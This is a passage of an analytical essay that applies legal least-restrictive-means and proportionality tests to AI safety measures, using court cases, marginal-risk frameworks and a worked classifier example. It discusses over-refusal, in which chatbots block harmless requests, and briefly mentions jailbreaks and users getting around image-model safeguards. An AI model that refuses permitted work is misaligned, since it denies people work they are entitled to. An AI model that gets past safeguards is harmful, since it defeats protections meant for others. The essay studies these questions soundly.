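# Applying least-restrictive-means tests to AI safety interventions

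## What a least-restrictive-means test asks

A least-restrictive-means test allows a burden only if no less burdensome measure would achieve the same aim equally well. Courts in North America and Europe apply versions of it when a government limits a right such as free speech, religious practice or privacy. The test is part of a wider doctrine called proportionality, which Prussian administrative courts developed in the late nineteenth century to limit police power. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later brought that doctrine into constitutional law.

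AI safety measures are steps to stop AI systems from causing serious harm or helping someone else cause it. These measures also burden people. For example, a chatbot may refuse to answer a harmless question about poisons, a company may keep copies of private conversations, or a government may stop a foreign buyer from getting chips. A burden here is any loss or hindrance to the people affected, including blocked work, lost privacy, delay, expense and exclusion. Applying the test means asking whether a less burdensome measure would have reduced the risk as much.

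*Holt v. Hobbs* (2015), a U.S. Supreme Court case, is a simple example of the reasoning. Gregory Holt, a devout Muslim in an Arkansas prison, wanted to grow a half-inch beard. The state's Department of Correction banned beards, except quarter-inch ones for inmates with a skin condition. Holt sued, and the Court ruled for him unanimously. A 2000 federal statute forbids governments from placing a substantial burden on a prisoner's religious exercise unless the burden is the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest. Holt had to show that his belief was sincere and that the ban substantially burdened his religious exercise. The prison then had to justify the ban.

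The prison gave two reasons for banning half-inch beards. Inmates might hide razors, drugs or phone cards in them, and a bearded inmate might shave to disguise himself. The Court agreed that stopping contraband and identifying prisoners were compelling aims, then considered less restrictive ways to achieve them. Guards already searched hair and clothing, so they could search a half-inch beard too, or have the prisoner comb it himself if they feared a hidden needle. To prevent disguise, the prison could photograph each man clean-shaven on arrival and again once his beard had grown. Its own handbook already required a new photograph whenever an inmate's appearance changed. The prison had no good answer to these alternatives. It also could not explain why it allowed quarter-inch beards and much longer hair on the head, or why most states and the federal government could run prisons while allowing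 beards.

The lower courts had sided with the prison on the same facts. The magistrate judge who heard the evidence said it was "almost preposterous" to think Holt could hide contraband in his beard, but still recommended dismissing the case, reasoning that prison officials deserve deference. The U.S. Supreme Court read the statute as letting courts respect officials' expertise while requiring the officials to prove their claims. The justices also considered how much security the prison would lose by letting Holt have his beard, rather than weighing the beard against prison security as a whole.

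Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that officials must answer the alternatives their challenger proposes but need not refute every conceivable one. Arkansas had not answered the alternatives proposed in this case.

### The four steps of proportionality

In Canada and Europe the search for a lighter alternative is one step in a longer inquiry. De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, gives the doctrine as academics present it, which comes to four questions about any measure that limits a right:

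1. Legitimate aim: does the measure pursue a goal that could justify limiting a right at all?
2. Suitability: does the measure contribute to that goal?
3. Necessity: is there an alternative that is less restrictive and equally effective?
4. Balancing: does the benefit of the measure outweigh its burden?

The least-restrictive-means test is the necessity step, and it rejects a measure only if a less restrictive alternative would be equally effective. Suppose a prison could search beards with a comb, which would miss one hidden needle in ten, or ban beards, which would keep out all of them. The comb is less restrictive but protects less, so the ban survives on a strict reading of necessity. Someone must then decide, by balancing, whether stopping the tenth needle justifies the burden on every prisoner who wants a beard. Necessity removes only burdens that add no protection. The measures that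 no alternative beats on both burden and protection form what one can call a burden-efficiency frontier.

Canada's courts follow the steps more openly than most. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows only limits on rights that the government can "demonstrably" justify, and in *R. v. Oakes* (1986) the Supreme Court of Canada turned that requirement into a test. Canadian courts call suitability "rational connection" and necessity "minimal impairment". Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law, describes rational connection as "not particularly onerous", since the government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the limit may further the goal. The guide identifies only one case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which a law passed every earlier step and failed at the final balancing. So most of the real dispute is over minimal impairment, the step between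 those two.

The result also depends on how the aim is worded. The Department of Justice Canada says the objective must be specific and cannot simply describe the means the legislature chose. If Arkansas had been allowed to define its aim as "keeping prisoners clean-shaven", no alternative could have achieved it as well as the ban.

### Strict and looser versions

American courts apply the formula from Holt's case, under the name strict scrutiny, to laws that target speech because of its content. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority called it "the most demanding test known to constitutional law". The justices could identify only one law that had passed strict scrutiny in a free-speech case, a ban on giving material support to foreign terrorist organisations, and in that case the Court had deferred to the executive branch on the facts.

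Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. A law passes if it serves an important interest and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The weakest standard, rational-basis review, requires only some conceivable reasonable ground for the law, and courts applying it do not look for alternatives.

The choice between these standards can settle a case before a court compares alternatives. *Paxton* concerned a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. In 2004 the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a federal law on similar material and found it probably unconstitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), the justices reasoned that filtering software on home computers was less burdensome than age checks and might work better. The challengers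 pointed to filtering software again in 2025. The majority accepted that it might be "equally or more effective" but upheld the Texas law because a state need not choose the least restrictive means under intermediate scrutiny. The two laws did differ, as the majority saw the earlier one as in effect a ban on adults' access, while Texas only asked adults for proof of age.

Justice Kagan and two colleagues dissented, saying they would have applied strict scrutiny and that Texas might well have passed. A Harvard Law Review comment on the ruling, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, quotes her remark that strict scrutiny "need not be a death sentence". The majority thought strict scrutiny works only if it is nearly always fatal. Anyone who wants to apply the strict version to AI safety has to choose between these views, because almost no safety measure would survive the majority's version.

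In *SUNY v. Fox* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court set a milder test for restrictions on commercial speech. The State University of New York barred private businesses from its buildings. In October 1982, campus police told a company's representative to leave a student's dormitory room, where she was demonstrating housewares, and arrested her when she refused. Students sued, and an appeals court held that the university had to show it had used the least restrictive means. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. It held that the "fit" between the government's ends and means must be reasonable, though not perfect. The measure must be "narrowly tailored", but it need not be the least restrictive one available. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the university's rule met this standard.

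Justice Scalia wrote in *Fox* that regulators must bear "the costs of distinguishing . . . the harmless from the harmful", but need not show that they have separated the two completely. He added that almost all the commercial-speech rules the Court had struck down were substantially excessive, and none had gone only marginally too far. Filters that screen requests to a chatbot also try to separate the harmless from the harmful, and they make mistakes. A filter would fail a strict least-restrictive-means test if a slightly more precise one existed and stopped as much harm, but under *Fox* it would fail only if it blocked far more than necessary.

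Canada's minimal impairment test lies between the two. The *Oakes* judgment required a law to impair the right "as little as possible", but later judgments relaxed this, requiring only that the measure fall within a range of reasonable options. Two of the refinements that the Department of Justice Canada lists are in tension. A government need not accept an alternative that works less well than its own choice, yet an alternative can count without achieving the aim to exactly the same degree, as long as it does so "in a real and substantial manner". Canadian judges therefore have some freedom to find that a slightly less effective but much less restrictive measure was good enough. In the comb example, this would bring part of the balancing forward into the necessity step.

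### "Less" or "least"

European lawyers disagree about whether necessity requires the *least* intrusive means or only rules out a measure when a *less* intrusive one would work. Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, takes the stricter view that the legislator must choose the means that least limits the right from all those that may advance the law's purpose. Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen, in *Clarifying the Necessity Requirement in Proportionality Testing* (2025), call the debate among legal philosophers "far from settled".

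Logically, "less" and "least" set nearly the same test. If no equally effective alternative is less intrusive, the measure is already the least intrusive of the effective ones. The words differ in how hard someone has to look for alternatives. "Less" suggests comparing the measure with alternatives that somebody has actually proposed, as in Justice Sotomayor's reading of *Holt*, while "least" suggests searching through everything possible and leaves the authority with one permitted answer.

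That last consequence troubled Judge Paul Lemmens of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Lavrysen (2018), in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*, describes the case. Turkish security forces had killed a couple's children. The parents asked for a burial in a particular city, but officials refused without giving reasons, and the authorities buried the bodies in another town at night, without the parents present and without a religious ceremony. The Court found a violation of the right to private and family life, and said there must be "no possibility of recourse to an alternative measure" that would do less damage and fulfil the same aim. Lemmens agreed that Turkey had violated the Convention, but he objected to this requirement. He argued that, taken literally, it would leave a state only one lawful option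 in any situation, when states ought to have a choice among several. He thought that failure to adopt a less damaging measure should count as one factor among others, though failure even to consider one could be decisive, at least where the interference was as grave as this.

Lavrysen distinguishes a substantive version of the test, under which the authority must adopt the less restrictive measure, from a procedural version, under which it must show that it seriously considered that measure. The Strasbourg judges have used both, sometimes in one judgment. In the Turkish ruling, they state the substantive rule and then fault the officials for not having considered alternatives. A case in which Hungarian police banned a small trade union protest on the road to Budapest airport shows a problem with the procedural version. The majority held that the police should have considered ways to let the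 protest go ahead, but three dissenting judges replied that the police had suggested another location. Lavrysen argues that a court fails to do its job if it accepts any show of consideration, and that if it closely examines the quality of the consideration, it is judging the substance again. Asking an AI company to document the alternatives it considered would raise the same problem, since the company could write the document after making up its mind.

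European Union data protection law uses both "less" and "least". According to *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen*, a notice from their Brussels research group, LSTS, a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to use personal data must meet the "less intrusive" standard, while the separate principle of data minimisation calls for the "least intrusive" means. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a privacy regulator, uses "least". The law firm Wiggin lists the regulator's steps for assessing necessity, which end with choosing the option that is effective and least intrusive.

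The wording of the test may not matter much in court, because judges give themselves wide discretion whichever formula they recite. Strasbourg Observers (2013), an academic blog on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, notes that the Court rarely applies necessity as a separate step. It usually treats the existence of a less restrictive measure as one factor in the overall balance, and it has sometimes identified such a measure and then gone on balancing anyway. De Hert argues more broadly that European judges like the technical vocabulary of proportionality but often do not follow its structure, and that the openness of the test lets in preferences that tend to favour the state. He suggests that explicit American-style levels of scrutiny might bring more clarity. This has some merit, because a court that names its level of scrutiny makes clear whether less restrictive alternatives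 count. But the parties may not learn the level until the case is over. In *Paxton*, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the trial court applied strict scrutiny, the appeals court rational-basis review and the Supreme Court intermediate scrutiny.

### The AI measures

Nearly all the measures relevant here concern AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and similar tools. The simplest to describe is refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as how to make a nerve agent. The burden falls on people, such as toxicology students or crime novelists, whose requests resemble dangerous ones. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless request.

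A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Because it works separately from the main model, it can catch some that the main model would have let through. When it blocks something harmless, it burdens the same innocent users as a refusal does, and running it adds some cost and delay for everyone else.

Monitoring means the provider records or reviews how people use a model, so it can spot misuse that no single request would reveal. The burden is lost privacy, and it falls on every user whose conversations the provider keeps, including the great majority who do nothing wrong. The burden is heavier for hospitals and law firms than for most users, because they owe confidentiality to other people.

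Developers use capability limits to try to make the model itself unable to do something dangerous, for instance by leaving certain biology papers out of its training data. These limits don't require anyone to hand over personal information, but they withhold the knowledge from vaccine researchers as well as would-be poisoners.

Access controls keep a capability available but restrict who may use it. For example, a developer might offer a tool for finding software flaws only to security firms that have proved their identity. These firms must complete paperwork and disclose information, while people who cannot qualify, perhaps because they work alone or live in an excluded country, lose the capability.

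A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it privately and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. Because the developer cannot recall published weights, limits on open weights range from delaying publication to forbidding it. These limits burden academic researchers, small companies and others who need a model they can inspect or run on their own machines.

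Compute oversight applies earlier, to the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Governments can require licences for exporting advanced chips, or reports on very large training runs. Chip makers, data centres and AI companies bear the direct burden. Export rules also restrict buyers in the excluded countries, whatever they intend to do with the chips.

### Whom the test binds

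In the legal settings where courts apply the test most fully, it binds public authorities. The prohibition in the statute in Holt's case begins "No government shall". The First Amendment, as the Congressional Research Service explains, limits the government's power to restrict what private people publish and read. The Canadian test puts the burden on whoever seeks to justify the limit, which is generally the government, and in Strasbourg states have to answer for their police and their governors.

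Least-restrictive-means tests were built for acts of government, such as export licences for chips or laws on publishing model weights, though whether a given rule touches a protected right is a further question. A company that trains its chatbot not to discuss nerve agents is normally making a private choice, and in American constitutional terms it is roughly like a bookshop that declines to stock a title. The same is true of the company's classifiers and its decisions about which customers get which model. No court would ordinarily ask the company to prove that a narrower refusal would have been less safe. Applying the test to such choices is a proposal, and the case for it rests largely on how much a few companies control.

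Data protection law is a partial exception in Europe. Covington's *CJEU finds customers title is not necessary data for the purchase* (2025) describes a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a railway company that required customers to state their title when buying a ticket. The court held that such a requirement is not "necessary" for performing the contract or for the company's legitimate interests if less intrusive means could reasonably achieve the objective just as effectively. This is effectively a least-restrictive-means test, and it binds a business. Prompts to a chatbot often contain personal data, so a developer that relies on either ground to store European users' conversations has to meet the same test. Refusing a prompt doesn't raise this issue, because it takes no more personal data than answering does.

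A restriction that a company carries out can also count as government action if a government ordered it. In *Paxton*, private websites checked visitors' ages because Texas had ordered them to, so the U.S. Supreme Court examined the order as a burden the state had imposed. A website that set up the same age check on its own initiative would not have violated the First Amendment. If a state required chatbots to refuse certain questions, a court could examine that order too.

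## Stating the aim and the risk a measure removes

Suppose a developer builds a filter that stops its chatbot from answering anything about biology. If the developer gives its aim as "block every biology question", the filter is necessary by definition, because no narrower filter would achieve that aim. "Keeping prisoners clean-shaven" would have had the same fault as a stated aim in Holt's case. If the developer's aim is instead to prevent significant help towards a biological weapon, the filter can be compared with narrower ones. The developer could block only questions about making pathogens more dangerous or spreading them, and still answer a student who asks how vaccines work.

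If a regulator's aim is as vague as "make AI safer", it can always say that a lighter alternative is slightly less safe, because almost any restriction would make AI safer by some amount. The Truth on the Market commentary *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) suggests asking where the risk attaches and whether the proposed fix targets that point.

Anthropic gave an example of a narrower aim in 2026, when it described the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5. Defenders need to find software flaws in order to fix them, so Anthropic aims to block only "high-uplift vulnerability finding", meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. Only a total block would have achieved the broader aim of stopping the model from finding any flaws. The narrower aim leaves room for ordinary code scanning, although Anthropic still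 blocks a large fraction of lower-risk requests as a safety margin.

### Actor, harm, path and reduction

A developer or regulator can avoid both faults by stating four things before choosing a measure:

1. The actor: who might cause the harm, and what skills, money and equipment they have.
2. The harm: what would happen, and on what scale.
3. The path: the steps from the model's output to the harm, and which of them the model makes easier.
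4. The reduction: how much less likely or less severe the measure should make the harm.

Security specialists call the combination of actor, harm and path a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, describes two ways to build one. Analysts can work back from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, to what an AI model might contribute. They can also work forward from something the model can do to possible misuse. The report recommends combining the two.

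Its examples include helping people with low or moderate skill make known chemical weapons, and helping highly skilled people develop new biological ones. These threats call for different measures. Filtering step-by-step instructions might stop much of the help an amateur needs, but filtering textbook biology would burden every student and do almost nothing to stop an expert who already knows the material.

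The reduction in risk is the hardest part to state. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest a form in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Older industries put specific numbers in such statements. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

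Instead, AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) objects that this makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate, because they are no longer tied to concrete scenarios of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on whether they had shown that their safeguards would keep risk within their stated tolerances. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, and six scored 10% or less. This is a serious gap for a least-restrictive-means test, because nobody can tell whether a lighter measure is equally effective without knowing how effective the original is supposed to be.

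A precise probability is probably too much to ask for, because there is little history to estimate it from. A rougher target can still be testable. For example, a developer might aim for an amateur with the chatbot to get no further towards a weapon than an amateur with a search engine. Researchers can check this with what *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls an uplift study, which measures how well people do a task with and without AI assistance.

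### The marginal-risk framework

The comparison with a search engine is a comparison of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The general idea is older than the AI debate. European transport regulation, for instance, has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. In AI policy it became prominent through the argument over open weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a policy brief that urged people to judge open models relative to closed ones or to earlier technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, then turned that advice into a procedure with six steps, based on threat modelling in computer security:

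1. Identify the threat: name the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that might be.
2. Describe the existing risk, meaning how much of this misuse happens or could happen without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, taking the existing risk and defences into account.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
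6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers worked through two cases and got opposite answers. One was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and patch flaws first. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for it, and they expected defenders to benefit from AI too.

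The other case was fake sexual images of real people. These also existed before open image models, and a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques. But open models let people without technical skill make pictures of a specific person on an ordinary laptop or phone, and users could easily get around the built-in safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in this case and few good defences. They thought it was generally too late to stop image models from spreading. But tracing the path from model to harm led them to a narrower measure that they considered feasible and warranted, a crackdown on versions tailored to making these images.

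The researchers also used the six steps to check seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models, and found the analysis incomplete in six. One study, for example, had shown that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. They said that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it isn't enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk.

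Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers only known risks and gives no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the added danger. It therefore helps with the suitability and necessity steps of a proportionality test, but not with balancing. Its results also go out of date. The low estimate for software flaws dates from February 2024, whereas Anthropic's 2026 classifiers are based on a concern that its model could find flaws no other model can. The method is still in use, though often not rigorously. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing tools and models.

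### When the baseline moves

Marginal risk depends on the baseline the new model is compared with. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. The example comes from a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. The rating depends partly on capability gain, or how much more an attacker can do with the model than with the tools they already have.

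Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when (by assumption) no other tool could. The capability gain is large and the jailbreak counts as severe. If the same thing happens with a present-day model, the capability gain and the overall rating are both zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. A safeguard against finding Log4Shell would have removed risk in 2021, but today it would only hinder people checking their own systems.

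In this example the baseline moved because defenders caught up. It can also move because another company releases a dangerous model. The marginal risk of the next model falls either way, but in the second case total risk rises.

The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases add up. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* points out that if ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total increase is about 10%, although each company can call its own share small. A company can also keep every step small by releasing models more often. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* similarly argues that when the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each new model may look safe by comparison while the combined danger becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)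 calls this a "slippery slope", especially for open weights, which developers cannot recall.

One commenter on the LessWrong post gave an extreme example. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 90% chance of failing to make it safe by then. The first developer to build one determines the outcome. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. A third raises it to about 89.3%, so it adds less than three percentage points of risk, even though it is taking part in a race that is very likely to end in catastrophe.

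Some companies have written this kind of comparison into their policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI first concluded that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the rival.

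Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is a sensible measure in general, but doubt that companies can make this comparison reliably. A company can't easily find out what a rival's model can do or how well the rival protects it. Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. The argument is weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, because more users means more people harmed. The researchers find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

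Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, would prevent the drift because the small steps would visibly add up. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this could handicap careful developers while others carry on with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline can also make a useless restriction look valuable. For example, a block on finding Log4Shell would still seem worthwhile today if it were measured against the tools of early 2021.

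The best reply to the objection is to use both baselines for different purposes. A fixed baseline shows whether the total risk has risen too far, which is relevant to the aim. Suitability and necessity depend on how much a measure would reduce the risk now, so they should be judged against the present baseline. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly followed this approach. It compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, and considered what competitors were doing only when deciding which safeguards to require.

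Measured against the present baseline, a rule that covers every company also removes more risk than a restriction on one. In the LessWrong example, restricting one of the ten companies prevents a 1% increase, while a rule for all ten prevents the full 10%. If the total is too high and no company can reduce it much alone, that is a reason to consider a common rule. Such a rule is a heavier burden and needs its own justification, and it would do little about weights that developers have already published.

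### Necessity depends on the threat model

The choice of threat model can decide whether a heavy measure is necessary. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) shows this with a different kind of AI safeguard, meant to protect institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals from more AI-assisted submissions than their staff can properly review. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

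The reviewers' workload is the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. Naito's lightest control caps how many submissions each verified person can make. A second scores submissions by features a computer can count, such as pages and patent claims. Anyone who exceeds the cap or the permitted score has to use a slower route and spend their own time on each submission. In Naito's example, they wait two hours or more, depending on the score, at an office that checks their identity. A submission at eight times the permitted score would require a sixteen-hour wait. Naito offers this only to show that such a route could work, and does not recommend it, partly because it would be especially hard on disabled people and those who live far away.

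Naito then applies the proportionality steps and concludes that necessity "holds only relative to the threat model". If AI increases the number of submissions but not the time each takes to review, the cap is enough and the slower route is unnecessary. In a simulation of this case, the cap kept the workload within capacity for all thirty years, while hiring and training reviewers without a cap failed in 94.5% of runs. But applicants might respond to a cap by packing more into each submission. When the simulation included growth in review time, the cap alone typically failed in year five, no later than hiring alone did, and adding the score delayed failure to year eight. The figures come from assumed growth rates, so they illustrate the reasoning and are not forecasts.

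The score also has a baseline problem, because it compares each submission with the median of past ones. If the institution kept updating that median, longer AI-written submissions would gradually become normal and the score would stop flagging them. Naito proposes fixing the reference period, ideally to a time before generative AI was widely used, and allowing only scheduled, published revisions of limited size. AI developers could adopt the same rule for the baselines they use to measure marginal risk.

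A fee for each extra submission is an obvious alternative to hours of waiting. Naito rejects it because the threat model includes submitters whose wealth differs by orders of magnitude, so a fee high enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many other people. Without that assumption, a fee might work as well as waiting and burden most people less, in which case the waiting rule would fail the necessity step. Defenders of a heavy measure therefore have a reason to assume a wide range of threats, and a challenger may do better to dispute one of those assumptions than to propose another alternative.

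## Comparing a measure with its alternatives

Once a developer has fixed the aim and the threat model, the necessity step is to compare a measure m with its alternatives. Let R(m) be the amount by which m reduces the risk, and B(m) the burden it places on people. The measure is necessary if no available alternative has an equal or higher R and a lower B.

R(m) is the expected harm without the measure minus the expected harm with it. In *R-BED*, a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) calculates the expected harm from a system's failures by multiplying the probability of a failure, the probability that it gets past the controls and hurts someone, and the average severity of the resulting harm. For example, a spending cap on an AI agent that issues refunds limits how much a mistake can cost, but doesn't make mistakes less likely. Srivastava treats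 misuse separately, but it can be broken down similarly into how often people attempt it, how often they get past the safeguards, and how much damage follows.

### Necessity as a frontier

Economists call an arrangement Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. The German legal theorist Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, argues that the necessity step requires Pareto-optimality. One of his examples is a German ban on Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice, which shoppers might have mistaken for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court found that a label would protect shoppers equally well. Replacing the ban with a label would let manufacturers sell their sweets without making shoppers worse off, so the ban was unnecessary.

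The suitability test makes the same comparison, with "do nothing" as the alternative. Germany once made people who wanted only a falconry licence pass a shooting examination. The examination burdened falconers and did not help ensure that they practised falconry properly, so dropping it relieved them without undermining that aim.

The burden-efficiency frontier described earlier is a Pareto frontier. (Strictly, a measure is also off the frontier if an alternative protects more for the same burden, though a court looking only for less burdensome measures would not object to that measure.) Along the frontier, more protection always means more burden, and some points are extreme. Having no safeguards at all is on the frontier because nothing is less burdensome. Shutting down a chatbot is also on it if nothing else reduces the risk as much. Choosing among the points on the frontier therefore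 requires balancing.

### The frontier applied to AI evaluations

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this account to tests of AI models. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks those models may pose. When a regulator demands such an evaluation, EU law requires the burden on the provider to be proportionate. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) traces the work to a workshop that its AI Office held in April 2025. Several of the researchers work at that office, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

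For an evaluation, effectiveness means how much it reveals about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria:

- Realistic: the evaluation reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and noisy inputs.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that none does.
- Specific: it tests abilities that matter to the particular risk.
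- Rigorous: it follows the science of measurement, so that its results are valid and reliable.

The burden of an evaluation can be divided into intrusiveness and resources. An evaluation is intrusive if, for example, it requires access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupts the service. Resources include the cost of developing the evaluation and the computing power, time and staff needed to run it.

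The researchers picture each evaluation method as a curve on a graph of burden against effectiveness. Each point on the curve is one version of the method, such as one with more test questions or better tools for the model. A version is suitable if it reaches a minimum level of effectiveness, and necessary if it lies on the frontier formed by all the curves.

Their worked example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing methods. HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a deliberately planted flaw. It is cheap and self-contained, but the task is much easier than a real attack, so success is only weak evidence that the model is dangerous, while failure is useful evidence that it is not. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and covers more stages of an attack, but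 the evaluator has to set up several systems. CyberGym tests the whole process from discovery to exploitation on a larger and more varied set of flaws, which makes its results statistically stronger, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method includes evaluations that neither of the others can match at a lower burden, so each is necessary at some level of effectiveness. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the least burdensome suitable evaluation and the most informative one can never be matched at a lower burden. Only the claim about the middle method needed evidence, and the researchers inferred it from the design of the tests, without measuring how informative or burdensome each test is. They present the case as a simplified illustration.

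To choose a point on the frontier, they suggest weighing the model's risk profile and the provider's capacity, including whether the provider caused some of its own constraints. A regulator could start with the light test. If the model clearly fails, it is unlikely to carry out a real attack, and testing can stop. If the model succeeds or the result is unclear, the regulator moves to more demanding tests until it is confident enough in its risk estimate.

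Researchers have not established how much information an evaluation must provide to be suitable, or how to decide when two evaluations are equally effective. They also need ways to make evaluations cheaper or less intrusive without losing information. Mougan and colleagues ask evaluation developers to document the burden and effectiveness of their own tests alongside those of others.

Safeguards are harder to compare with their alternatives than evaluations are. An evaluation's burden falls mostly on the provider, which knows how large it is and has every reason to report it. A safeguard's burden falls largely on users, who may not report it. A student whose request is blocked, for example, may close the window. The step-by-step approach also only partly transfers to safeguards. A weak evaluation does little damage if a stronger one follows before release. With safeguards, a developer can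 screen every request using a filter that takes little compute and send the suspicious ones to a better filter, but any requests the first filter misses never reach the second. People who want to get past a safeguard will also study it and change their methods.

### Two nearly equal classifiers

An invented example shows how the strict test applies to a safeguard. A chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. The developer can screen all requests with either of two safety classifiers. Classifier A misses 0.5% of harmful requests and blocks 5% of harmless ones. Classifier B misses 0.6% of harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones.

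| Per day | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| Harmful requests missed | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 50,000 | about 5,000 |

Classifier A passes the strict test because B, though far less burdensome, stops slightly fewer harmful requests and so isn't an equally effective alternative. The test therefore allows the developer to block about 450,000 more harmless requests every ten days to stop one more harmful request.

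Whether this is worthwhile depends on the harm. If each wrongly blocked request wastes one minute of someone's time, stopping one more harmful request takes 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's working time. That would be absurd for stopping a phishing email, but it might be worthwhile if even a small fraction of the missed requests led to a pandemic. The necessity step cannot distinguish these cases because it does not take into account how much harm a missed request does.

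Before arguing over the difference, the developer should check whether adjusting a classifier would remove it. Most classifiers give each request a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off for blocking. A lower cut-off blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, so each classifier can be plotted as a curve, like the evaluation methods in Mougan and colleagues' graph. If B could match A's 0.5% miss rate by raising the share of harmless requests it blocks from 0.5% to 0.7%, A would fail even the strict test.

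### How equal is "equally effective"?

If B can't be tuned to match A, the result depends on how literally one takes "equally effective". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court takes it very literally. When it upheld pandemic limits on private meetings, it required clear proof that an alternative works equally well "in every respect" (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2021). Masks and distancing did not qualify, because no reliable evidence showed that they reduced infection as much as preventing people from meeting. The court also gave the legislature wide room to judge such facts in an emergency. Under this version of the test, B would not count as an alternative.

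The rule that an alternative need only achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner" comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's 2009 decision in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*. Alberta required every licensed driver to be photographed and stored the photographs in a database to detect identity theft. Members of a Hutterite colony believed that the Second Commandment forbade them to be photographed. They asked for licences without photographs, stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes". They argued that only a few hundred people were likely to want one, whereas more than 700,000 Albertans had no licence and so no photograph in the database.

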